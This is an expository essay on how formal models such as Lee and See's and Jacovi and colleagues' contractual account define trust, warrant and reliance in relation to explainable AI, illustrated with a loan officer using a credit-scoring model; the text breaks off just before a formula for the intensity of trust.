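# How formal models connect trust in AI with explainable AI

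## Basic concepts of trust and explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that gives people information about how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. The field grew as machine-learning models came into use in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where even developers cannot follow how many of these models reach their outputs. Researchers want explanations for several purposes, such as finding errors or checking a model for unfair treatment, but very often the purpose they give is trust. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, lists gaining users' trust among the main reasons for producing an explanation. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a later review, found that researchers generally assume explainability will "build trust", but that the evidence about when it does is unclear. Kästner and colleagues named this assumption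 the explainability-trust hypothesis in 2021. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes the experimental evidence on it as mixed and inconclusive.

The hypothesis that explanations increase trust can mean several things. Suppose a loan officer uses a credit-scoring model that recommends approving or refusing each application. The bank adds explanations showing which facts about the applicant weighed most in the recommendation, and a month later it announces that she trusts the model more. This could mean that she feels more confident in it, that she overrides it less often, or that she is right to follow it when she does, because the explanations help her spot recommendations that rest on a mistake. Any one of these can happen without the others. She might feel reassured but make the same decisions, override less because her manager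 has begun to count overrides, or catch more errors but lose confidence because she has seen how the model goes wrong.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used nearly this setting. Participants decided on 15 loan scenarios with each AI system and then filled in questionnaires. Their average trust rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. This small first study provides evidence that explanations raise confidence, but the ratings don't show whether participants followed more of the good recommendations or more of the bad ones.

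### Trust, distrust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude in which the user believes that an AI will do what they expect and accepts the risk that it may not. Accepting the risk matters as much as the belief. An officer who thinks well of an AI but reworks every file herself has not accepted that risk, because she does not rely on the AI's work.

Distrust is the belief that the AI will not do what the user expects, together with a refusal to take the risk. It differs from a mere absence of trust, since an officer who first used the model this morning may not have a view of it either way. Visser and colleagues treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, drawing on work by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) on relationships at work. In that account, low trust shows itself as a lack of hope or confidence, high distrust shows itself as vigilance and suspicion, and a person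 can have high trust and high distrust at once. The two attitudes can be compatible if they concern different behaviours. For example, the officer may trust the model on salaried applicants and distrust it on the self-employed. The evidence for two dimensions is weaker than the argument for them, and Visser and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work on distrust repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them.

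Distrust matters here because a good explanation can produce it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the first widely used explanation methods, and tested whether explanations helped people identify classifiers that did not deserve trust. Yet the paper also described explanation as a way of getting people to trust machine learning. Visser and colleagues find the same emphasis across the field. Researchers know that explanations can expose errors, but when they write about explanations in general terms, they promise more trust.

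Trustworthiness is a property of the AI, its capability to do what the user expects. It influences the user's trust but does not determine it, because this attitude also depends on personality, prior experience and the look of the interface. People can therefore distrust a capable system or trust a poor one.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's output, whatever the user's attitude towards it. A bank officer relies on a model she does not trust if the bank requires her to follow it. She may also trust the model but not rely on it because she has no time to open the software. Reliance also depends on users' confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray observed in 1994 that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so two people with the same trust in a system may use it differently.

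Researchers still mix the terms "trust" and "reliance". *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) treats reliance as "demonstrated trust". In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, participants' "subjective trust" correlated weakly (r = .26) with how often they used the AI's explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) considers the trust questionnaire essentially a measure of "subjective reliance" and reports the same figures under that name, so a reader who went by the labels would count one result as two.

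### Two older models

Most later accounts of trust in AI build on a model of trust between people in organizations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wanted to explain why an employee trusts a manager or a manager trusts an employee. They defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, based on the expectation that the other person will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them.

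The willingness depends on perceptions of the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the domain at issue. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from self-interest, and integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. A general propensity to trust others, which varies from person to person, adds to all three. Mayer and colleagues distinguish the willingness to take a risk from the act of taking it. A person takes the risk only if their level of trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The outcome then changes their perceptions. For example, a manager who hands over an important account and sees it handled badly will think less of the employee's ability.

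Two of their distinctions apply well to AI. First, predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him enough to bring it. Second, trust is always for something in particular, so the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what for.

Other parts of the model are harder to apply to AI. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to parties that people perceive as acting with volition. They note that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather without trusting it. A credit-scoring model has no goodwill towards the loan officer and holds no principles, so it is unclear whether the officer can trust it as they would a colleague or only take a risk on it, as the farmer does with the weather.

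Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, offered a way around this difficulty. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and allowed the agent to be a machine. They replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose, matching them to the older terms as follows. The right-hand column applies them to the loan officer.

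| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | What the loan officer would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does, now and in the past | How often have its recommendations turned out well? |
| Integrity | Process: how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Does it weigh income and debts in a sensible way? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it | Did they build it for this kind of loan? |

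Benevolence thus depends on the designers' intent. This seems right, but it means that trust in a machine's purpose is partly trust in the people who made it.

Explanations mostly supply information about process. Lee and See argue that people draw inferences from one basis of trust to another, so an officer who understands how the model evaluates an application can estimate how it will perform on applicants unlike any she has seen. This is probably the best reason to expect explanations to improve trust. However, Lee and See also hold that information does little to make trust more appropriate unless designers present it in a form that suits how people come to trust.

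Lee and See consider trust appropriate, or calibrated, when it matches the automation's capability. They call trust that exceeds this capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, although a person can trust a system too little without believing that it will fail. They also describe the resolution of trust, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust, the user's judgement is too coarse to be of much use, even if it is about right on average.

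### Misuse and disuse

The practical worry behind calibration and resolution is older than explainable AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

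Disuse can be reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In a hypothetical system where a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, an alarm that catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases would be false about ten times out of eleven. An operator who starts to ignore it has correctly learned that most of its warnings are false.

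A trusting disposition does not necessarily lead people to misuse automation. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that found the opposite of what one would expect. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with a high tendency to complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with a low tendency. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but leave the question for further study.

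Research on AI advice has since shifted to individual decisions. Overreliance now usually means following wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental papers that measured appropriate reliance and stresses how much it differs from trust. If the credit model is right on 80% of applications and the officer trusts it to exactly that degree, her trust is calibrated, but she still does not know which recommendations are wrong.

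### What users see in an explanation

Explanations of AI outputs come in a handful of recurring kinds:

- With a feature attribution, the officer sees a list of facts about the applicant, each with a number or bar for how strongly it counted towards approval or refusal.
- With a counterfactual, she sees a change that would have reversed the recommendation, such as a somewhat higher income.
- With an explanation by example, she sees earlier applicants who resemble this one, and what became of their loans.
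- With an inherently interpretable model, such as a short points table, she sees the whole calculation and can redo it by hand.
- With the written reasoning of a language model, she sees a passage of ordinary prose that gives grounds for the recommendation.

These kinds of explanation differ in faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output. The points table is that process. LIME, which produces feature attributions, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. As *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes it, LIME samples inputs close to the one in question and gets the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions and reports the features with large coefficients as the important ones. The officer therefore sees an approximation, which is uncertain because it depends on which nearby inputs the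 method happened to sample. A language model's written reasoning is another output of the model, and it may or may not describe how the model arrived at the recommendation.

### What a formal model is for

*Contextual Trust* (2023) argues that trust needs a definition, because we have no reason to believe that explainability guarantees trust if we don't know what trust is. Formal models are attempts to provide that definition. They range from verbal definitions that state the conditions an attitude must meet to count as trust, precisely enough to decide cases, to probability models in which trust or reliance is a quantity and an explanation changes its value.

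In the loan officer's case, even a little formal notation helps distinguish greater reliance from appropriate reliance. P(follow | right) is the probability that she follows the model when its recommendation is right, and P(follow | wrong) is the probability that she follows it when it is wrong. Explanations make her rely on the model more if they raise her overall rate of following it. They make her rely on it appropriately if they raise P(follow | right) or lower P(follow | wrong) without making the other worse. The following invented figures assume 100 applications, of which the model gets 80 right, and an officer who can only approve or refuse, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision.

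| | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | All recommendations followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Explanation B | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

With explanation A, the officer follows the model far more often, and her decisions improve. But she follows right and wrong recommendations at the same rate of 90%, so she has not learned to tell them apart, and she would make more right decisions (80) by always following the model. Explanation B barely changes how often she follows the model but improves her decisions much more. An experimenter who recorded only the overall rate of following would prefer A. Raees and Papangelis warn more generally that when a system is accurate, compliance alone raises performance and can be mistaken for appropriate reliance.

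A formal model makes a claim testable. Almost no result would refute the claim that "explanations build trust", since some measure will usually have gone up. Explanation A would, however, refute the more specific claim that explanations lower P(follow | wrong) without lowering P(follow | right).

Formal definitions of trust have drawbacks. Lee and See's diagonal, for instance, assumes that trust and capability lie on a common scale, but it is far from obvious how to compare a questionnaire score of 4.22 out of 5 with an accuracy of 80%. A definition can also be precise but describe something other than the concept it was meant to capture.

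### How researchers define trustworthiness today

Calibrated trust requires some agreement on what trustworthiness is, but there is little. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) screened 235 articles that used the word in the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. They kept the 43 that did substantial work on the concept and grouped them under seven themes. Some researchers treated trustworthiness chiefly as transparency, and others as auditing and compliance, ethical conduct, accountability to society, or technical reliability. Some wrote about how human the AI appears, and some adopted a definition from Mayer and colleagues, Lee and See, or a standards body.

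Mehrotra and colleagues also checked the 43 papers against the dimensions of trustworthiness in an international standard. Transparency appeared in 21 of them, accountability and explainability in 12 each, robustness in 4, and safety and reliability in 3 each. If trustworthiness is the capability to do what the user expects, reliability should be central to it. The imbalance is probably smaller than it looks from these counts. Accuracy comes up often in the full texts, so some researchers may discuss reliability under another name, and the FAccT conference has transparency in its title, which may raise the count for transparency.

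Still, this emphasis affects whether the explainability-trust hypothesis can be tested. If a researcher includes transparency in the definition of trustworthiness, a transparent AI is by definition more trustworthy in that respect, and no experiment can show otherwise.

Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers confuse measures of trust, such as rating scales and reliance behaviour, with measures of the properties that would justify it. Of the 43 papers, 34 described no explicit step to verify or validate what they measured. Even the formal accounts of trust fall under different headings in this classification. Jacovi and colleagues' account, which is built around warranted trust (trust caused by the AI's trustworthiness), is listed under technical reliability, while Ferrario and Loi's, which connects trust with not monitoring the AI, is listed under transparency.

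## Trust as the belief that an AI will keep a contract

A loan officer may trust a credit-scoring model to be accurate but not to treat men and women equally. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) formally define trust in terms of particular behaviours like these. They call the behaviour a user expects of an AI a contract, and they base trust on the user's belief that the AI will keep it. They also ask what caused the belief, because a user can be right about an AI for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

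### Risk and anticipation

Jacovi and colleagues start from a simple definition of trust between people, close to that of Mayer and colleagues. A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Such trust makes social life predictable enough for people to cooperate. Jacovi and colleagues keep two parts of this for AI: trust requires risk, and its purpose is to let the user anticipate what the AI will do.

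A risk is an event that the user does not want and that may follow from the AI's output. The user has to recognise that the event would be bad for her and that it could happen. Jacovi and colleagues use credit scoring as their example. The loan officer's risk is that an applicant whom the model scored well later defaults. For an applicant who has a say in whether the lender uses the model, the risk is that the model leads the lender to refuse him a loan he deserves or charge him more for it.

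Under this condition, an officer who cannot imagine the model being wrong does not trust it, because she perceives no risk, although in ordinary speech we would call her very trusting. The condition also disqualifies much research. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed ERASER, a collection of seven language datasets that researchers use to test explanations, and judged that only two or three of the tasks were both laborious enough for people to depend on an AI and serious enough for a mistake to matter. One was inferring from a clinical trial report whether the treatment had an effect.

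Anticipation means knowing in advance how the AI's decisions will turn out for the user. It is the goal of trust, but a user can trust an AI without achieving it. The officer may trust the model completely and still be wrong about what it will do next.

### The contract

The idea of a contract comes from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant, who analysed trust as the belief that someone will keep a commitment. The contract can be a legal document or just a shared expectation. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) gives an example of each. A legal contract might require an air traffic system to calculate collisions correctly and within a set time. Shoppers may expect a website to recommend products accurately and fairly, and may not care whether it can explain its choices.

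Being right is therefore only one contract among many. Jacovi and colleagues mention a medical model that is useless for the classification it was trained on but reveals correlations that help researchers look for causes. They suggest taking contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover robustness, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination, among other requirements. They match many of these requirements with explanations or analyses that could support them, since an explanation that helps with one contract may be useless for another. For example, a feature attribution showing that the credit model gives great weight to postcodes would help the officer judge whether the model treats groups equally, but not whether the bank keeps applicants' data private.

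The guidelines also list explainability as a requirement. If the contract is that the AI will be explainable, adding explanations makes it more trustworthy by definition. Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that this argument assumes its conclusion.

A contract covers a context as well as a behaviour. A medical model may do well on samples that resemble its training data and badly on samples with unusual features, so a user can trust it only with the first kind. Including the context helps with a problem that the psychologist Robert Hoffman raised about treating trust as a single quantity. He was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents, and equally sure that it would crash on long ones with many high-resolution images. Jacovi and colleagues reply that his trust has a level for each contract but no single level overall.

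A contract specifies what an AI must do but not how. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which adopts the contractual definition, gives the example "maintain accuracy above 90%" and notes that different machine-learning models can achieve it. Two models can therefore deserve the same trust even if an explanation would show that they reason differently.

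### The definitions

Jacovi and colleagues can now define their terms. With H for the human, M for the AI model and C for the contract, the definitions are as follows:

- **Trustworthiness:** M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- **Trust:** H trusts M to C if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what M does.
- **Distrust:** H distrusts M to C if H believes that M is not trustworthy to C and refuses that vulnerability for this reason.
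- **Warrant:** H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness caused it, and H's distrust is warranted if M's lack of trustworthiness caused it.

Miller, one of the four authors, later restated the definitions of trust and distrust with "if and only if", which makes the conditions necessary as well as sufficient. Under these definitions, the officer who thinks the model is capable but reworks every file neither trusts nor distrusts it.

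Defining trustworthiness as capability departs from sociology, where a person usually counts as trustworthy if they did not betray someone's trust. Jacovi and colleagues think this test suits people because luck and intention complicate human conduct. For example, it is hard to say whether someone was trustworthy if they were able to help and meant to, but caught a cold. An AI has no intentions, and they regard its capabilities as well defined, so capability can determine whether it is trustworthy. Regarding the capabilities as well defined seems optimistic, since a bank often doesn't know how its model would perform on applicants unlike those it has already seen.

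### Warranted trust

Trust is defined as warranted if changing the model's ability to keep the contract could change the user's trust. The change to the model only has to be possible in theory.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. A developer with a large budget can afford both an attractive interface and an accurate model, so the two tend to go together, although neither causes the other. Suppose a user trusts the model because its interface looks professional. Her trust is unwarranted, because it would not change if the developer made the predictions worse but left the interface alone. It would be warranted if it were based on the predictions, because it would then fall as they got worse. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study by Ghassemi and others of a clinical tool whose interface could increase doctors' confidence in the tool without significantly increasing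 their accuracy.

Trust in a trustworthy model can also be unwarranted. If the model behind the polished interface is excellent, the user will never be let down, but her trust is still unwarranted because the model's quality did not produce it. She would trust the model just as much if it got worse, and she would distrust an equally good model with an ugly interface. Miller's two-by-two table omits this case by classing all trust in a trustworthy machine as warranted, although his text repeats that trustworthiness must be the cause.

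Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust is ethically desirable only if it is warranted. Ferrario and Loi find this too extreme, since unwarranted trust may sometimes benefit everyone it affects. The corresponding claim about distrust is more useful in practice. Few models will keep every contract that matters, but people whose distrust is warranted can still use an imperfect model because they know where not to depend on it.

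### Understanding the reasoning and trusting the tests

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which trustworthiness can cause trust. The first, intrinsic trust, comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model actually reached its output, and this reasoning must match her priors, the views she already holds about good reasoning. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient doesn't need to follow the studies, as long as she can see that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims.

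Being able to understand a model is not enough reason to trust it. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but a layperson who reads one built for a specialist task cannot tell which branches make sense. It is also not enough for an explanation to match the user's priors, because the explanation may be wrong and the model's actual reasoning may not match them. These priors can be modest. Someone using a text classifier may know only that the number of commas should not affect the result, and an explanation showing that the model ignores commas gives her a small reason to trust it. An explanation about things she has no view on gives her no such reason, even if it is accurate and easy to understand.

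Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as essentially trust in an evaluation. It requires a trustworthy model and a trustworthy way of testing it, and the tests are trustworthy if only a model capable of keeping the contract could pass them. They give three sources of such evidence:

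- **Expert opinion:** a specialist examines the model's reasoning or behaviour, and other people accept the specialist's verdict.
- **Results in use:** the bank looks at what the model did with real applications. These cases are realistic, but the bank cannot choose them, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.
- **Test sets:** developers run the model on cases with known answers. These may not resemble the cases it will meet later, but developers can design them for a particular contract, for example by comparing its performance on two large groups of people of different races.

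Results from use and from test sets are good evidence that a model keeps a contract only if the data represent the cases in question, conditions do not shift too much over time, and the measure captures the contract. The last condition is difficult to meet for fairness, which has several formal measures that no model can satisfy all at once. A model that passes on one measure has kept a contract about that measure, which may not be what the public means by fair treatment.

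In an example from *Contextual Trust*, the same explanation can give a specialist intrinsic trust but leave a layperson dependent on extrinsic evidence. A model diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and an explanation method marks the areas that influenced its diagnosis. An ophthalmologist can judge whether the marked areas contain the right kind of lesion. A layperson may not be able to tell a lesion from dust on the lens, and would have to rely on the finding that specialists agreed with the model more than 94% of the time.

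Some researchers doubt that intrinsic trust is needed. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that being able to interpret a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it, but that interacting with it as a black box is both. It scores contractual trustworthiness as the subjective likelihood that the model will keep a particular contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour. *Contextual Trust* agrees that trust does not require explanation, since soldiers trust their platoon leaders without hearing the reasons for an order.

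Jacovi and colleagues make the narrower claim that explanation seems uniquely suited to causing intrinsic trust in general users. If the bank has thorough and relevant test results, explanation may add little. Explanation matters more for applicants the tests did not cover, as Lee and See's point about process suggests. But the officer then depends on her own view of what good reasoning about those applicants would be.

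### What explanation is for

In place of the general claim that explanations build trust, Jacovi and colleagues give three possible purposes:

1. to increase the trustworthiness of the AI;
2. to increase the user's trust in a trustworthy AI;
3. to increase the user's distrust in an untrustworthy AI.

Each purpose applies to a stated contract, and the result should be warranted trust or warranted distrust. Explanations can therefore succeed by reducing trust, as when a bank's officers lose trust in a discriminatory model after the bank adds explanations. *Contextual Trust* gives the example of a mechanic who says that he hit the hood with a wrench and the car started. His explanation may be accurate, but it gives the customer good reason to take the car elsewhere.

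The claim that explanation can increase trustworthiness is harder to accept, since describing a model does not seem to change it. Jacovi and colleagues support it with a model that is right 50% of the time on a two-way classification, the same as a coin toss. A user who knows only this accuracy seems to have no reason to trust the model to be correct. But if its errors are not random, and an explanation reveals that it does better on some groups than on others, the user can anticipate when it will be right, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

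The paper gives only the 50% figure, so the following numbers are invented for illustration. Of 100 applicants, 50 are salaried and 50 are self-employed. The model is correct for 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed ones, and the officer must approve or refuse each application.

| What the officer does | Right on salaried (of 50) | Right on self-employed (of 50) | Right overall |
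|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model every time | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Follows it for the salaried and decides the rest herself, with 70% accuracy | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Follows it for the salaried and reverses it for the self-employed | 45 | 45 | 90 |

When there are only two possible answers, a model that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, if the user knows which one she has. If the model were right about half of the applicants in each group, with no other pattern in its errors, she would be right about only half of them whether she followed its answers or reversed them. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than trust in its general performance.

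This conclusion is important, but it supports explanation less than it appears to, because a simple breakdown of the model's past accuracy by type of applicant would reveal the same pattern without explaining the model's reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues note that well-calibrated probabilities, where a model's stated confidence reflects its uncertainty, can have a similar effect. An explanation is more useful than these alternatives only if it shows why the model fails on self-employed applicants, and therefore whether it will keep failing on them.

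The example also fits the definitions awkwardly. The officer believes the model will be wrong about self-employed applicants, which sounds like distrust. Yet she still accepts a risk, because she reverses the model's answers and would decide wrongly if it started getting these cases right. She is trusting it to keep a contract to be wrong nine times out of ten, which nobody would write. Her results also improve because she uses the model differently, and Ferrario and Loi object that the explanation left the model itself unchanged.

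### Warrant does not fix the level of trust

Warranted trust differs from calibrated trust, although Jacovi and colleagues note that other researchers sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated". Ferrario and Loi observe that if trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, a causal link between them does not justify any particular level of trust. In an invented example, the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, but the officer's estimate that a given recommendation is right falls only from 0.95 to 0.94. Her trust is warranted because it changed in response to the model's capability, but she now overestimates its accuracy by 34 percentage points.

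Jacovi and colleagues propose that researchers testing for warrant treat the size of the change in trust as the degree of warrant, which would show that this officer barely responds. But a second officer whose estimate fell from 0.60 to 0.25 would match the model's decline exactly and still be far too pessimistic both before and after it. Trust can also be at the right level without being warranted. A user who gives a model an 80% chance of being right because its interface is attractive is perfectly calibrated if the model happens to be right 80% of the time. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws the same distinction, stating that warranted trust can be expected to be mostly appropriate but that appropriate trust may be unwarranted.

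The word "theoretically" also makes the definition of warrant too broad. If any imaginable change in the model counts, almost all trust is warranted to some extent. Even a user who trusts a model because she likes its interface would presumably stop trusting it if it began to approve every applicant, including those with no income. The definition needs a range of realistic changes, and probably a number for how strongly trust responds to them.

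Trust can also be warranted but unjustified. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who stops checking a medical AI's outputs because a new function displays summary statistics of its training data. The statistics may be related to how well the system works, but they are a poor reason to stop checking. Miller concedes that the model of trust is simplified and that trust is a sliding scale, perhaps better represented by a probability. The likelihood score in *Trust in AI* is a step toward such a representation. Unlike a verdict of "warranted", a probability that the model will keep a contract can be too high or too low.

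### When the user's priors are wrong

Intrinsic trust depends on the user's idea of good reasoning, which may be mistaken. Suppose an officer is convinced that self-employed people are bad risks, and the model marks them down heavily. The explanation is faithful, she understands it, and it matches her view, so it meets both conditions for intrinsic trust even though the model is rejecting good applicants.

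Now suppose the developers correct the model, and its accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. The new explanation conflicts with her view, and her trust falls. Her trust changed when the model's capability changed, so it meets the definition of warrant as worded, even though it moved in the wrong direction. Requiring trust to rise and fall with trustworthiness would easily rule this out, but Jacovi and colleagues do not state this condition.

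They do say that a prior is relevant only if it is useful for keeping the contract. This restriction helps a researcher who already knows which priors are sound, but the officer may hold her good and bad priors with equal conviction. The opposite problem arises when a model is more accurate than experts because it uses patterns they don't recognise. Its reasoning then matches nobody's priors, so only extrinsic evidence can support trust in it.

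Jacovi and colleagues also write that a model is more trustworthy when its observable reasoning matches the user's priors. Read literally, this would make the same model more trustworthy for one officer than for another with different priors, which conflicts with their definition of trustworthiness as the model's capability. The claim makes more sense if it means that a match with sound priors is evidence that the model is capable.

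### Trust in the developer

People often trust an AI because of who made it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest, for instance, that people who face discrimination have more incentive to trust tools from teams that represent them. But they treat this as trust between people that extends to the AI by proxy, and leave it out of their model. They also say that whether such trust is warranted is ill-defined, because their definition of warrant does not apply to people.

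This omission matters because most extrinsic trust depends on trusting people. The loan officer did not test the model herself. She has a report from the developer or from someone the bank hired, and she has to believe that they tested the model honestly and on suitable cases. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which expert to believe is a matter of interpersonal trust, and the same applies to believing a published accuracy figure. Lee and See had included the designers' purpose among the bases of trust in automation, but the contract account has no equivalent.

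### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would object to the framework's first step because they think people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. The distinction goes back to Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that people feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, but disappointed when something they merely relied on fails. In this debate, "reliance" means counting on something without expecting goodwill or commitment from it, which is broader than acting on an AI's output.

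Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies the distinction to AI by comparing three accounts of trust. All three require the truster to have confidence in the other party, believe them competent and be vulnerable to their actions. The rational account requires only these and treats trust as a prediction. The affective account adds that the other party acts out of goodwill, and the normative account adds that they have a commitment to the truster and can be held responsible for breaking it. AI can satisfy only the rational account, because it feels nothing towards its users and cannot bear blame.

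Ryan then argues that the rational account does not describe trust. He uses Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but few people would say that the women trust him. If Ryan is right, the belief that an AI will keep a contract is a prediction of the same kind. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* similarly argues that AI systems in medicine can be reliable but not trustworthy.

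Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intent to AI systems, even though these are tools. A user who sees human-like intent in an AI may feel betrayed by it, and not just disappointed, as they would be by a stool that collapsed. Jacovi and colleagues therefore define AI, for their purposes, as automation to which the user attributes intent, and accept that people rely on other automation without trusting it.

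This reply may well describe users' psychology accurately, but it does not show that their attitude is appropriate. Ryan had already considered the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's similar idea that people may have "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social beings. Ryan answered that such trust is misplaced because it deceives people about what the machine is. The reply also makes the theory's application depend on how each user sees the machine. If one officer thinks of the credit model as a colleague and another thinks of it as a spreadsheet, only the first can trust it, even if both hold the same beliefs about its accuracy and take the same risks.

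The framework itself also relies little on attributing intent to the AI. Its conditions for trust are a belief about capability and an acceptance of vulnerability, and a user can meet both without thinking that the AI intends anything. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) similarly argues that because AI lacks intentions, trust in it mainly concerns ability and reliability. *Contextual Trust* also defends the idea of trusting a machine without seeing it as a person. Its author trusts his phone to keep his photos and messages without imagining that it wants to help him. He counts this as more than reliance because the phone is so integral to his projects that its failure would damage his own ability to act.

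For the study of explanation, much of this dispute is about words. Whether the officer trusts the model or relies on it in the philosophers' sense, she has a belief about what it will do, and researchers can ask what caused that belief and whether an explanation would improve it. Ryan also fears that calling an AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it, a practical concern that a change of vocabulary does not remove. Jacovi and colleagues partly share this concern. They chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. If a credit model breaks its contract, then, the applicant's complaint is against the company that built it or the bank that used it.

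## Trust as relying on an AI without checking it

A loan officer who believes the credit model is accurate may still reassess every file it scores. On the contract account, she does not trust the model, because she refuses to depend on it, but most of that account concerns her belief and what caused it. Other philosophers give more weight to whether she checks. Annette Baier wrote in 2013 that trust "itself involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", and Onora O'Neill warned in her BBC Reith Lectures that institutions endanger trust when they try to rebuild it through ever tighter control. On this view, the more closely people check something they rely on, the less they trust it.

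Defenders of this view call it "trust as anti-monitoring". It makes the explainability-trust hypothesis harder to satisfy because, on this view, an explanation builds trust only if it leads the user to check less, and reading an explanation is often a way of checking.

### Simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, distinguish three forms of trust. They use "control" to mean gathering or processing further information about whether the other party is reliable.

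- **Simple trust** is the willingness to rely on someone or something for a goal without planning any control. It requires no belief about the other party. A tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel has simple trust if she speaks none of the language and cannot question him.
- **Reflective trust** is the belief that the other party is trustworthy, which here means that it has properties that are good reasons to rely on it without control.
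- **Paradigmatic trust** combines the two. The person believes that the other party is trustworthy and is willing to rely on it without control.

Simple trust and reflective trust can each occur without the other. People under time pressure delegate work to new colleagues they have no opinion about. Two co-workers from countries that were once at war may each conclude from experience that the other is trustworthy, but be unable to stop checking the other's work. Ferrario and colleagues call these forms "deviant" and suggest that most people who talk about trust mean the paradigmatic form.

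One person can have different forms of trust in the same AI. In one example, a senior data scientist helps build a prediction system for a company. She understands how it works, so she can have paradigmatic trust in it to make reliable predictions. But she lacks the background to judge the company's business, and gaining it is not part of her role. If she relies on the system to serve the company's wider goals, she has only simple trust in it for that purpose.

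None of the three forms requires goodwill or moral commitment from the machine, so the account avoids much of the dispute over whether people can trust AI at all. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) gives a further reason to prefer undemanding definitions. If only agents can be trusted, we lose some of our ability to say that we distrust an AI. But an undemanding definition makes simple trust hard to tell apart from plain reliance, since the tourist may just have no better option.

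### How much someone trusts

If trust means less checking, researchers can try to measure it by the amount of checking. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, propose a formula for what they call the intensity of trust. It uses four quantities, all of them estimates by the person who trusts:

- G is what she expects to gain if the other party succeeds.
- L is what she expects to lose if it fails.
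- m is the cost of the monitoring she plans when she starts to rely on it.
- p(m) is the probability of success she expects with that much monitoring.

From these they calculate the "stakes", by which they mean the expected result of relying on the other party, before subtracting the cost of monitoring:
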